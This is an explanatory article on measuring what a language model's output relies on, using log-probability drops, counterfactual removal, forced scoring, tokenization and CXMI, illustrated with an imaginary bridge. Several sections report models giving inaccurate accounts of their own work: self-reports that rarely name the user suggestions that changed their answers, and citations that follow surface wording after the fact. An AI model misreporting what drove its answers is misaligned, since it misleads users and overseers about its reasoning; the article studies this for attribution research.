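# Conditional likelihood as a measure of what a language model's output relies on

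## What it means for a model to rely on part of its input

The conditional likelihood of a text under a language model is the probability the model assigns to the text, given everything that comes before it. Researchers use it to study where a model's answers come from. They take a passage the model wrote, remove a sentence or a document from the model's input, and compute the probability of the same passage again. If the probability falls a lot, the passage seems to have depended on the removed text. People use language models to answer questions from search results, legal files and medical documents, and to check such an answer, a reader needs to know which part of the input, if any, produced it.

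### Tokens, probabilities and an imaginary bridge

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To write a sentence, the software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers each time. Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable token.

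Suppose a user gives a model a note about an imaginary bridge: "The Velden bridge opened in 1931. It carries two lanes of traffic. It has granite towers." The user asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers, "It opened in 1931."

The context is the material the model receives besides the question, which here is the note, and the response is the model's answer. A span is any unbroken run of tokens from the response. The most important span here is "1931", which for simplicity counts as one token. A source is a part of the input whose effect we want to measure. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses single sentences as sources, but a source can also be a document, a paragraph or a word. It can also be text the model wrote itself. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang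 and Madry, 2025) treats parts of that reasoning as sources for the final answer.

Most work in this area uses the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called its log-probability and measured in nats. A token that the model is certain of has a log-probability of 0, and less probable tokens have more negative values. If the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90 after the words "It opened in", the log-probability of "1931" is about −0.11. If the probability were 0.03, the log-probability would be about −3.51. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a longer text, which is a product of next-token probabilities, into a sum.

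### Reliance as counterfactual dependence

The answer "1931" matches the note, but that alone doesn't show it came from the note. If the bridge were famous, the model might have learned the date during training and given the same answer without the note. We can check by removing the first sentence of the note and asking again. If the model now outputs "1928" or "I don't know", the original answer depended on that sentence.

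A language model's output relies on a source if the output would have been different, or less probable, had the source been absent or different. This definition applies an old idea about causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* states as "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". The best-known theory of this kind is David Lewis's, from 1973.

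Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turn the idea into a procedure. They give a model a question and a piece of information that points to a known answer, such as a suggestion from the user, and record the model's answer. Then they withhold the information and collect four new answers. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most one of the four new answers matches that answer. It counts as non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer with it, or if at least three of the new answers match the suggested answer anyway. If exactly two match, they leave the case unscored. For the Velden bridge, suppose only 3% of answers would be 1931 without the first sentence. Then more than 99 times in 100, at most one of four new answers would be 1931, and the sentence would count as influential.

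Counterfactual dependence is narrower than causation because it misses cases of preemption, where a backup cause would produce the same effect if the actual cause failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about how his theory treated preemption led Lewis to revise it fairly radically. A language model that has learned the date of a famous bridge has a backup of this sort. It may well read the year off the note, but it would answer "1931" without the note too, so the removal test finds no dependence. Zhou and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that their measure captures "dependence, not internal reliance". They reserve "reliance" for what happens inside the model and use "dependence" for reliance in the counterfactual sense.

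Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe the same gap as an ambiguity in the question. Someone who asks whether a passage contributed to an answer may mean the passage's text or the knowledge it carries. Removing the passage takes away only the text, so if the model also learned the fact in training, the passage can score near zero even though it is the evidence a reader would want to see.

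### Causing a statement and supporting it

The word "attribution" has two meanings in this literature, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) named corroborative and contributive. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement. A source might contain the statement word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. This support doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model produced it. Contributive attribution looks for sources that mattered to a particular model when it produced the statement. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. *ContextCite* applied the distinction to the context, where removing a source takes far less compute because it doesn't require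 training a new model.

The two kinds of attribution can give opposite results. Suppose the note had instead said, "Workers began the Velden bridge in 1928 and it opened in 1931," and the model had answered, "It opened in 1928." The sentence in the note caused this answer, since without it the model would have had no reason to mention 1928, but it contradicts the answer. A search for corroboration would find nothing in the note. A contributive method would point to the sentence, and a reader who looked at it would see that the model had misread it. The reverse happens with the famous bridge, where the note supports an answer that the model would have given anyway.

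Many systems cite documents in their answers, and readers naturally assume that the cited document supports the statement and that the model got the statement from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, require both for a citation to be faithful. In their example, a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as it would if the model had taken the answer from the document.

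In one test of how weakly citations can depend on documents, short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, were each pasted into another document, and the model was run again. It cited the altered document in 57% of cases when that document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random, so the 57% figure applies to one model and one condition. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and also checked how often it cited the same document without the pasted words. In the main condition, the pasted words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for about 3% on a set of web passages.

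In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there. So the citation followed surface wording. The case doesn't show where the name came from, because the model could have taken it from the Ledger article both times or from training both times. To find out, one would have to remove the article and see whether the answer changes.

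### Truth, confidence and plausibility

If the note contained a misprint and the bridge opened in 1913, the answer "1931" would be false but would depend on the note just as much. We can therefore measure reliance without knowing the right answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) go further and argue that tests of explanations should not use human-provided correct answers at all. An explanation method ought to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and correct answers reflect what people think the model should have done.

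The probability a model gives a token measures its confidence in that token, but reliance on the note is measured by how much that probability changes when the note is removed. For a famous bridge, a model might give "1931" a probability of 0.90 both with and without the note, so its confidence doesn't depend on the note. Another model might give "1931" a probability of 0.40 with the note and 0.01 without it, so it relies heavily on the note even though it remains unsure.

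Jacovi and Goldberg separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They imagine a system that explains each prediction by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when the prediction is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because they could tell from the highlights which predictions were correct, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that people's judgements of explanations measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness.

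Explanations that language models write about themselves raise the same problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, could work against faithful explanations. Zhou and colleagues tested self-reports by asking eleven leading models to end each answer with a line naming the information it depended on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of cases, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The mean of each model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones was between 0.50 and 0.66, where random guessing scores 0.50. Asking a model what it used is therefore a poor substitute for removing part of the input and seeing how the output changes.

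Even a removal test does not show the process inside the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness uses a proxy with its own assumptions. Sun also found that highlighted words with high faithfulness scores are not necessarily good indicators of whether a model used its context. Counterfactual reliance is a more modest target than faithfulness to the whole process, because it concerns what the model would output under a different input, which an experimenter can test.

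### Why researchers use probability

An experimenter could measure reliance by collecting new answers after each removal and counting how many changed, as Zhou and colleagues do. With four new answers, the count has only five possible values. A person or a model must also judge whether two differently worded answers agree, and Zhou and colleagues used another language model for this.

Probability avoids much of this. It is graded, so it can show that the first sentence of the note matters a great deal to "1931" and that the granite towers hardly matter. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness in degrees because a strict verdict of faithful or unfaithful is nearly useless when a critic can almost always find a counterexample. Probability also needs no human labels, since the experimenter compares the model with itself under two inputs. The model already computes a full next-token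 distribution at every step of generation. To score an existing answer under a changed input, the experimenter feeds the answer back in and reads off the probability of each token. This requires access to the probabilities, which some closed models don't provide.

Suppose that removing the note's first sentence lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.90 to 0.03. The model would then almost certainly give a different answer. The probability can also change while the answer usually stays the same. For the famous bridge, the note might raise the probability of "1931" from 0.80 to 0.95. The procedure of Zhou and colleagues would usually call the note non-influential, because at least three of four answers without it would tend to give the same year. The log-probability still changes by about 0.17 nats. Whether the response relied on the note then depends on whether reliance requires the answer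 to change without the note, or only to become less probable.

A further difficulty is that removing a source can make a span less probable by changing only how the model words a claim. Worledge and colleagues consider a model that gives the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source led the model to write "3,475,000 meters", the original words would become less probable, but the stated fact would be the same. If it led the model to write "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim itself would change. A score computed from the original words could drop in both cases, so a drop alone doesn't show how much the claim relied on the source.

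## How the probability of a text splits into next-token terms

A language model computes probabilities for one token at a time, but the text a reader wants to explain is usually a phrase or a sentence. The chain rule of probability expresses the probability of the whole text as a product of next-token probabilities, each of which the model can compute.

### From two tokens to any number

Suppose a model has received the note about the Velden bridge and the question about its opening year. In 80 of 100 answers the first token is "It", and in 90% of those 80 answers the second token is "opened". That makes 72 answers in 100 that start with "It opened", so the probability of this beginning is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If x stands for everything in the model's input and the vertical bar means "given", the calculation is:

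P(It, opened | x) = P(It | x) × P(opened | x, It)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(opened | x, It) equals P(It, opened | x) divided by P(It | x). Multiplying both sides by P(It | x) gives the rule, P(It, opened | x) = P(It | x) × P(opened | x, It).

For a third token, we treat "It opened" as a single event and apply the same rule again, which adds the factor P(in | x, It, opened). Continuing in this way for a text of n tokens, r₁ to rₙ, gives the general form:

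P(r₁, …, rₙ | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, write each factor as the probability of the text up to and including a token, divided by the probability of the text before that token. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the full text.

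The chain rule is an identity, so it holds for every probability distribution and does not assume that tokens are independent. For example, "1931" might have a probability of 0.05 as the first token of the answer and 0.90 after "It opened in", whereas under independence it would have the same probability everywhere in the answer. The chain rule uses 0.90 because that factor is conditioned on all the earlier tokens. Some older language models, called n-gram models, add the assumption that a word depends only on the few words just before it. In such a model, the note would be too far back to affect the probability of the year.

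The rule also holds if we take the tokens in another order, but most language models compute probabilities only from left to right. The probability of "1931" therefore depends on "It opened in" and not on the period that follows.

### Forced scoring

Forced scoring, which many papers call teacher forcing, means feeding an existing text to the model instead of letting it generate one.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, first converts the input and the response into a list of token numbers. The input contains the note and the question. It usually also contains special tokens, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe as marking where the user's message begins and ends. The response tokens follow the input tokens.

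The model then processes the whole list in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. At every position it outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. In the usual kind of language model, the computation at a position uses only the tokens up to that position, so the model cannot see the token it has to predict. One pass can therefore score every token of the response, whereas generating the response takes one step per token. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the same property to avoid repeating computation. When two inputs begin with the same text, it processes that text once and reuses the stored results, and the scores stay the same apart from rounding.

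Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose that after "It opened in" only three tokens have a noticeable probability: "1931" with a logit of 5.00, "1928" with 2.29 and "1930" with 1.89. Raising e to these powers gives 148.4, 9.9 and 6.6, which add up to 164.9. The probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04.

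The experimenter keeps only the probability of the token that actually comes next in the response, here "1931", and ignores the others. The logits for "1931" are at the position of "in", because the output at each position predicts the following token. Finally, the experimenter takes the natural logarithm of each probability and adds them up. For the full answer, with values rounded to three places, the calculation looks like this:

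| Token | Probability given everything before it | Log-probability (nats) | Product so far | Sum so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.800 | −0.223 |
| opened | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.720 | −0.329 |
| in | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.684 | −0.380 |
| 1931 | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.616 | −0.485 |
| . | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.609 | −0.495 |

The answer has a probability of 0.609, or a log-probability of −0.495. Almost half of that log-probability comes from "It", the largest single term, because the model could also have started with "The bridge" or "1931". Only −0.105 comes from the year, so the 0.609 does not measure how sure the model is of the year.

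### Scoring a span in the middle of a response

Because each token has its own term, an experimenter can score any span by adding up the terms of its tokens. The response tokens before the span, called its prefix, stay in the model's input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a selected statement this way, using the probability of its tokens given the context, the question and the response so far.

The span "in 1931", for example, has the prefix "It opened". The span's conditional probability is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and its conditional log-probability is −0.157. For "1931" alone, the prefix is "It opened in" and the conditional log-probability is −0.105. One forward pass over the full response gives both log-probabilities.

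A span's score measures how probable its tokens are, given the exact text that precedes them in the response. It is not the probability that the year 1931 appears somewhere in the answer, because about 32% of answers in the example do not start with "It opened in", and many of those would also give the year as 1931.

### Sums, means and the end of the text

Adding up log-probabilities gives longer texts lower scores. If every token of a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.90, the answer has a probability of only about 0.5%. Some researchers therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. The mean for the bridge answer is −0.099 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.91. The mean makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but it is not the logarithm of the text's probability. It can also hide a single important token among many tokens that are easy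 to predict. When we compare scores with and without a source, a sum and a mean can rank long and short spans differently.

Another choice is whether to count the end of the text. The product of the five token probabilities in the table is the probability that the response starts with "It opened in 1931.", whether or not it continues. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the prefix probability in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. To get the probability that the response is exactly this sentence, we multiply by the probability that the model then produces the special token that marks the end of a text. If that probability is 0.97, the complete answer has a probability of 0.591 and a log-probability of −0.526.

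A span in the middle of a response has no end token, but leaving the end token out of the probability of a whole response can hide the effect of a source. For example, if the user had added "Answer in one sentence", the instruction might hardly change the probabilities of the five tokens but greatly raise the probability of stopping after them.

Models also differ in which token marks the end of a message. According to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a guide to recording the tokens that AI agents generate, GLM-4.7 stops by generating a marker that opens the next message. If the next message comes from a different kind of sender, the software replaces that marker, so the saved conversation contains an end token that the model didn't generate.

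### The distribution the software samples from

The probabilities in the table come directly from the model's logits, but the software that generated the answer may have changed them before picking each token. Most commonly, it divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 gives the most probable tokens a larger share, and a temperature above 1 evens out the shares. With the three candidates above, "1931" has a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1, 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and 0.68 at temperature 2.

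Many systems also cut off improbable tokens. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen value, removes the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With a cutoff of 0.95, it would keep "1931" and "1928", which together have a probability of 0.96. The probability of "1931" would rise to about 0.94, and that of "1930" would fall to zero. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token, giving it a probability of 1.

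The model computes one distribution, and the software samples from another, which has been adjusted by temperature and cutoffs. We need the adjusted distribution to learn how often users would see an answer. For attribution, the model's own distribution is usually more convenient. A token that falls below a cutoff has an adjusted probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token would make the score of a whole span minus infinity. Under greedy decoding, a token's adjusted probability stays at 1 as long as it remains the most probable, even if the model's own probability for it changes a lot.

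An experimenter therefore has to know which distribution a program reports. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that version 1 of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it used for sampling, so they had to modify it to get them. Anyone who mistakenly compares adjusted probabilities with unadjusted ones will see differences that have nothing to do with the context.

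### Rounding and access

Two computations of a score can give different results even with the same distribution. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Servers often process several requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions.

Differences between programs can be much larger than this. Yao and colleagues ran a model with identical weights in vLLM and in the training software FSDP, and got significantly different token probabilities. For certain tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. This is a strong reason to compute every score in a comparison with the same program and settings. Scoring the same text several times before removing anything also helps, because a change no larger than the spread between those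 runs is not evidence of reliance.

Access to the probabilities can also be partial. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, a framework for training AI agents, OpenAI's public interface returns log-probabilities but not token IDs. Forced scoring also requires the probabilities of tokens that the experimenter supplies, and an interface that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens it generates can't provide them. Experimenters avoid these problems by using models whose weights they can download. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues all tested their methods on such models, from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families.

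When a model's probabilities are unavailable, counting how often it repeats an answer can give an estimate for a common answer such as "1931", but this is of little use for a long sentence that might appear word for word once in a million answers.

### One text, many token sequences

The same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways, although the discussion so far has assumed only one. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes this method as starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies these merges in the same order, so a given text always produces the same tokens. Researchers call this the canonical split.

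The smaller pieces remain in the vocabulary, however, and a model can generate them. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" can be one token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three single letters. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Llama 2's tokens can spell out the paper's own abstract in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways.

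The probability of a text, as a string of characters, is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits into tokens. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "19" and "31", and that after "It opened in" the model gives "19" a probability of 0.001 and then "31" a probability of 0.5. This second split of "1931" adds 0.0005, for a total of 0.9005. Probabilities are never negative, so the probability of any one split is a lower bound on the probability of the text.

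Computing the full sum, known as marginalizing over tokenizations, is impractical for all but short texts. Geh and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard, which places it among counting problems with no known efficient method. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021), Cao and Rimell argued that researchers should nevertheless use the sum to evaluate models, and they estimated it with importance sampling. This method involves drawing some splits at random from a simpler distribution, dividing the model's probability for each split by the probability of drawing it, and averaging the results. The division corrects for some splits being more likely to be drawn than others.

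Chirkova and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how much probability the usual practice misses. They took texts of 800 tokens, drew 30 splits of each, and expressed the gap as a percentage of the text's log-probability per character. For GPT-2, the gap was 0.30% on news, 0.45% on Wikipedia, 1.56% on Twitter posts and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, it ranged from 0.10% on French to 1.31% on Basque and 1.32% on Twitter posts. They suspect that long and complex words cause much of the gap. Cao and Rimell had earlier found a negligible effect on text like the model's training data. On other text, they found a 0.9% to 1.9% improvement in perplexity, a measure based on the mean log-probability per token.

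These percentages are small, but the gap adds up over a long text. On Wikipedia, the gap for GPT-2 was 0.005 bits per character, or 5 bits (about 3.5 nats) over 1,000 characters, which is large when comparing two log-probabilities. Much of the gap may cancel when we score the same tokens under two different inputs, but these experiments did not test that.

Averages also hide rare words whose probability is mostly on splits other than the canonical one. Geh and colleagues found that for the word "tongueless", Gemma gives 47% of the probability to the canonical split and 52% to "tongue" followed by "less". For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split "Hyp", "nop", "atu", "rist" has only 0.04%, while "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" has 99.48%. Scoring only the canonical split would make that word's log-probability 7.8 nats too low.

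### How often models leave the canonical split

For attribution, it matters more how often a model's own responses are non-canonical. Geh and colleagues had models generate text without a prompt and found that longer responses were less likely to be canonical. Most of the non-canonical responses were not in English, and many were code or used unusual characters.

Vieira and colleagues provide another estimate by restricting models to canonical splits and rescaling the remaining probabilities. This raised the log-probability of every canonical text by the same amount, which was 1.4 bits per text for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain depends only on the total probability the model originally gave to canonical texts, and 1.4 bits corresponds to about 38%. More than half of the texts this model generates without a prompt therefore contain at least one non-canonical split. This can be consistent with the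 small gaps that Chirkova and colleagues measured, because a model that rarely departs from the canonical split at any one word has many chances to do so in a long text. Short answers to a question, such as the one about the bridge, should contain far fewer departures.

### When the span is a word

A related problem appears when the span is a word, because a token can end before the word does. In many tokenizers, including those of the GPT models, a token that begins a word includes the space before it, and nothing marks where the word ends. Pimentel and Meister give the example "She saw the mark". The token "mark" could be the whole word or the start of "marker", so its probability covers both cases.

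To correct this, Pimentel and Meister multiply the probability of the word's tokens by a fraction. The numerator is the probability that a new word or the end of the text follows "mark". The denominator is the same probability for "the", which excludes continuations such as "then". The same forward pass provides both numbers.

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024), by Oh and Schuler, proves that without such a correction the probabilities of all possible next words may not add up to 1. In one example, a sentence begins "I was a mat in". After "mat", the token "ron" is very likely because it completes "matron", so "in" gets a low probability. Part of the penalty for the odd word "mat" therefore falls on "in". In an attribution experiment, a source's effect on one word could likewise show up in the next word's score.

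Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier studies of reading times and word lengths with corrected probabilities. The measured quantities changed by small but statistically significant amounts, and the conclusions stayed the same. The correction matters even less for a longer span, because the numerator of each word's fraction is the denominator of the next word's, so everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator.

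### The first condition for measuring reliance

A likelihood score can measure what a response relied on only if the scored tokens are the ones the explained model produced. Saving a response as text and tokenizing it again can change the tokens. LMSYS gives the example of a model that generates "Hel" and "lo", which the tokenizer later turns into the single token "Hello". In vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, "H" and "AVING" become "HAV" and "ING". The text is identical in both cases, but the new score is for a token sequence the model did not generate. NVIDIA lists re-tokenization among the causes of mismatched log-probabilities when developers train a model on its own saved output.

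Cutting the text can have the same effect even if every token was canonical. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer represents a blank line as two tokens when more text follows it, but as one when the text ends there. Cutting a response after a blank line and tokenizing the piece again would therefore change the tokens in the next span's prefix. It's safer to cut the original list of tokens.

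The input can also change when chat software uses a template to combine a conversation's messages into one text. LMSYS reports that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Suppose a model reasons about the bridge, answers "1931", and then receives a second question. If an experimenter rebuilds the conversation with one of these templates and scores the first answer, that reasoning will be missing. The experimenter has accidentally ablated the reasoning, so the score can't show how much the answer relied on it. Templates can also add spaces to the commands that a model writes to call other software, and according to vLLM's article, some programs even correct the model's errors in those commands.

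The remedy is to save the token numbers when the model generates the response. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them for both the input and the response. Decoding the response's token numbers to text and tokenizing that text again shows whether the split was canonical.

Editing a response before scoring it breaks the condition more obviously. Suppose someone changes "It opened in 1931." to "The Velden bridge opened in 1931." for clarity. In the example, "It" has a probability of 0.80 as the first token, so "The" can have at most 0.20, and the new first term is −1.61 or lower. The year now follows a different prefix, so its term may change too. These terms may still be useful for other purposes, but they measure how likely the model was to write the edited sentence rather than its actual answer.

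The same applies to scoring with another model, although this can work as an approximation. Liu and colleagues scored responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with smaller models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly to save computing time. On a set of questions that require information from several documents, the small models' attribution scores correlated strongly with those of the large one. The half of the sources that a small model ranked highest included about 90% of the important ones. They could then rescore the retained sources with the large model, which gives exact probabilities for the shortened context but not for the original one.

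This approximation depends on the two models having learned similar facts. Trinh and colleagues compared models with versions given extra training on some of the facts in the context. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the two versions' agreement on which passages mattered most was only 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the model and the attribution method. A model that has already learned when the Velden bridge opened may rely little on the note, so its scores are a poor measure of how much another model relied on it.

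## Comparing the same span with and without part of the context

A single probability doesn't show what a span relies on. If the model had ended its answer with "I hope this helps", that stock phrase might have had a probability of about 0.60 with or without the note.

In ordinary writing, the last few words are often enough to predict the next one. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using news, stories, government reports and meeting transcripts. They hid all but the last 32 tokens from the model, then revealed more until it ranked the correct next token first by a clear margin. In texts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens. They tested only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, so the share may be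 lower among harder tokens.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model relied on the context either. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) gave models linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. When they removed examples that a question depended on, the models rarely declined to answer and often still gave the right answer.

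### The log-probability drop

To measure how much an answer relies on the note, we score the same answer twice, once with the note in the input and once without it. If c is the context, q the question and r the response, the log-probability drop is:

drop(r) = log P(r | c, q) − log P(r | q)

The drop is positive if removing the note makes the response less probable, and zero if the probability stays the same. Because the drop is a difference between two log probabilities, it is the logarithm of the factor by which the note raises the probability of the response.

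By the chain rule, each of the two log-probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Subtracting the sums term by term gives:

drop(r) = Σₜ [log P(rₜ | c, q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log P(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)]

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, derive the same equation for whole sentences. The split is exact because both runs score the same tokens in the same order. For the bridge answer, it looks like this:

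| Token | Probability with the note | Probability without the note | Ratio | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.134 |
| opened | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.057 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 1931 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 4.500 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| Whole answer | 0.609 | 0.0055 | 110 | 4.701 |

The answer is 110 times as probable with the note as without it, so removing the note lowers the answer's log probability by 4.70 nats. The year, "1931", accounts for 4.50 nats of that drop, or 96%. In the earlier example, removing only the first sentence left "1931" with a probability of 0.03, a drop of 3.40 nats. The drop is larger here because the whole note is gone, including the mention of granite towers, which might hint at an older bridge.

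The drop for a shorter span is the sum of the terms in that span. "It opened in" comes before "1931" in both runs, so the term for "1931" leaves out any effect the note had on the choice of those earlier words. The term also doesn't show which other years would become more probable without the note.

### From mutual information to CXMI

The log-probability drop has the same form as pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly two particular outcomes are associated. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) credits the measure to Church and Hanks (1990). For a response and a context, given the question, it compares the probability of the two occurring together with the probability they would have if they were independent:

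PMI(r; c | q) = log [P(r, c | q) / (P(r | q) × P(c | q))]

The chain rule turns the numerator into P(r | c, q) × P(c | q). The factor P(c | q) then cancels, leaving log P(r | c, q) − log P(r | q). *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this derivation for a single next token and the most recent part of its context.

The two quantities can still differ, because P(r | q) means something different in each. In PMI, it is the average probability of the response over all the contexts that might have come with the question, while in the log-probability drop it is the probability the model gives the response when the context is missing. Suppose half of all possible notes give the year 1931 and the other half give 1940, and the model repeats the year it reads with probability 0.90. The average probability of "1931" is then about 0.45, and its PMI with our note is 0.69 nats. Deleting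 the note lowers the model's probability of "1931" from 0.90 to 0.01, a log-probability drop of 4.50 nats.

Averaging PMI over all pairs of outcomes of two variables gives their mutual information, which *PromptNCE* (2026) describes as how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) applies this definition to prompts and a model's responses. Mutual information is also the difference between two entropies, as *L²M* (2025) shows. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of a variable, so it is low when the variable is easy to predict.

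True entropies require the true probabilities of sentences, which nobody knows. In 2020, Bugliarello and colleagues therefore used cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to real text, to measure how much a sentence helps a model predict its translation. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, extended this to the surrounding sentences and called the result conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). If x is the sentence to translate, y its human translation and C the surrounding sentences, the estimate from N test sentences is:

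CXMI ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Cᵢ) − log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

A single model, trained on varying amounts of context, computed both terms. With two models, differences in design or training could also change the probabilities. In English-to-German translation, the first sentence of context helped the most, and further sentences added less.

Fernandes and colleagues also compared CXMI with tests in which the right translation depends on an earlier sentence. For example, the English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German. They correlated each sentence's CXMI score with whether the model chose the right translation with the context but not without it. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These correlations are modest, perhaps partly because the score covers every word in the sentence while the test concerns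 only one.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* removes the average and applies the formula to a single sentence or word. When the same model is used for both terms, this pointwise version, P-CXMI, is the log-probability drop. The paper notes that P-CXMI could in principle apply to any task where a model generates text from an input. It tests the measure on talks translated from English into 14 languages and examines the words with the highest scores. Many were pronouns, verb forms or polite forms of address that had to match earlier sentences.

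### Why the average drop is never negative

CXMI scores translations that people wrote, and its average can be negative if the context makes a model worse at predicting them. For attribution, we usually score responses that the model generated with the full context. If we drew many such responses from the model's own distribution and computed the drop for each, the average would approach the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions with and without the context:

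KL = Σᵣ P(r | c, q) × log [P(r | c, q) / P(r | q)]

The KL divergence is never negative. Let t be the probability of a response without the context divided by its probability with the context, so that the drop is −ln t. For every positive t, ln t is at most t − 1. The average of t over responses drawn with the context is the sum of their probabilities without the context, which is at most 1. The average of ln t is therefore at most 0, so the average drop, which is the KL divergence, is at least 0. It equals 0 only if the context doesn't change the distribution.

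The drop for a single answer can still be negative. With the note, the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90, "1928" 0.06 and "1930" 0.04. Suppose that without the note the first two fall to 0.01 and 0.02, but "1930" rises to 0.08 because a round number is a reasonable guess. The drops are then 4.50, 1.10 and −0.69 nats, and their average, weighted by the probabilities with the note, is 4.09. If the model answered "1930", the drop would be negative even though the note strongly affects what the model tends to answer.

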